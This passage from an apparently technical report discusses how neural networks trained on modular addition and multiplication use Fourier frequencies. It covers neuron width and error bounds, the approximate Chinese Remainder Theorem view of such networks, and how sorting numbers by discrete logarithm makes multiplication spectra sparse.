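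The network of He and colleagues has about 46 neurons at each of its 11 frequencies. If its phases were perfectly even, its bound would be about 0.5, similar to those in the table. Using every frequency therefore does not prevent this kind of proof if the layer is wide enough.

At p = 113, giving each of the 56 frequencies 24 neurons takes 1,344 neurons, three times the width in the max-margin theorem. At the theorem's width of 448, each frequency gets eight neurons, and the error bound is about 2.9, which is too large to prove anything. The actual error with eight evenly spaced phases would be only about a tenth of the signal, so such a network could work well even though this proof couldn't verify it. Extra neurons can therefore make an all-frequency network easier to verify without adding frequencies.

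### One abstract algorithm for both kinds of network

McCracken and colleagues argue that networks that use few frequencies and networks that use all of them carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets, which are called cosets.

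A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie next to one another on a given frequency's circle. They prove that single-frequency ReLU neurons in the first layer are active on approximate cosets that contain the right answer. Each frequency then favours a different set of candidates, and every set contains the right answer.

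Networks with composite moduli were expected to learn the exact theorem, but they often learned only one frequency that matched a factor of the modulus, alongside others that didn't. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. These findings led to the broader definition.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some support for a common algorithm by comparing hundreds of networks at p = 59. Transformers with ordinary attention and with constant attention form nearly the same disc-shaped pattern in the first layer, although Zhong and colleagues had assigned them to different algorithms, Clock and Pizza. Networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side form a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a projection of it. All these networks had trainable embeddings, so the comparison doesn't include one-hot networks that use every frequency.

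The abstraction is broad partly because its definition allows an approximate coset to be an unbroken arc of any length. For a fixed b, the input to a single-frequency neuron is a cosine in a plus a constant. If this input changes sign, it is positive on one unbroken arc. Almost any single-frequency ReLU neuron therefore fits the definition, and the universality claim adds little to the claim that each neuron has one frequency.

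The comparison with remainders is also misleading when the modulus is prime. In the ordinary theorem, every remainder is necessary. In the example above, without the remainder after division by 7, seven candidates are left, with no reason to prefer any of them. In an ideal network, a single frequency already ranks the right answer first, and further frequencies only widen its lead rather than rule out candidates.

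More importantly for width, the abstraction leaves out K. McCracken and colleagues' template uses a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, which is far from full coverage when the modulus is large. Treating both networks as the same algorithm is reasonable for recognising addition inside an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't help predict how many frequencies a network will learn, how much damage it can tolerate or how many neurons each frequency needs. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not give the number of neurons needed per frequency.

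### Would addition look sparse in another order?

Whether a spectrum looks sparse depends on how the numbers are ordered, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows for modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, which suggested an algorithm less interpretable than the one for addition.

The reordering works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents, or discrete logarithms. For instance, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. With the numbers sorted by exponent, the transformer's embedding had four key frequencies: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Sorting also raised the embedding's Gini coefficient from 0.07 to 0.58, where 0 means an even spread and a value close to 1 means almost everything is in one place. Transformers trained with ten different primes between 59 and 113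 had four to seven key frequencies.

The same is unlikely for addition networks that use every frequency, because their individual neurons already look simple in the ordinary order. In the multiplication network, even individual neurons looked complicated in that order, with a neuron's strongest frequency holding only 5% of its energy on average.

Reordering the numbers also cannot reduce K without changing which sums are correct. When the modulus is prime, the only reorderings that preserve addition multiply every number by the same nonzero constant. This rearranges the frequencies without merging any, so K stays the same (this report's own argument).

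The multiplication result also comes from a transformer with a trainable embedding, a kind of network that uses few frequencies for addition too. It doesn't show that every network trained on multiplication is sparse once the numbers are sorted by discrete logarithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites 2024 work by Doshi and colleagues, who wrote down weights that let networks with squaring activations multiply. Their solution contains the discrete logarithm in its weights and needs all frequencies. A wide one-hot network might therefore use every frequency for multiplication even after sorting.

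The logits of a maximum-margin network that uses all frequencies can be called sparse over the possible answers because they form a single spike, but that spike contains every frequency. Each neuron in the network has only one frequency, with nonzero weights for almost every number. In a five-frequency network, the weights and logits are both made of the same five frequencies, so a person can describe the whole computation with one short list of frequencies.
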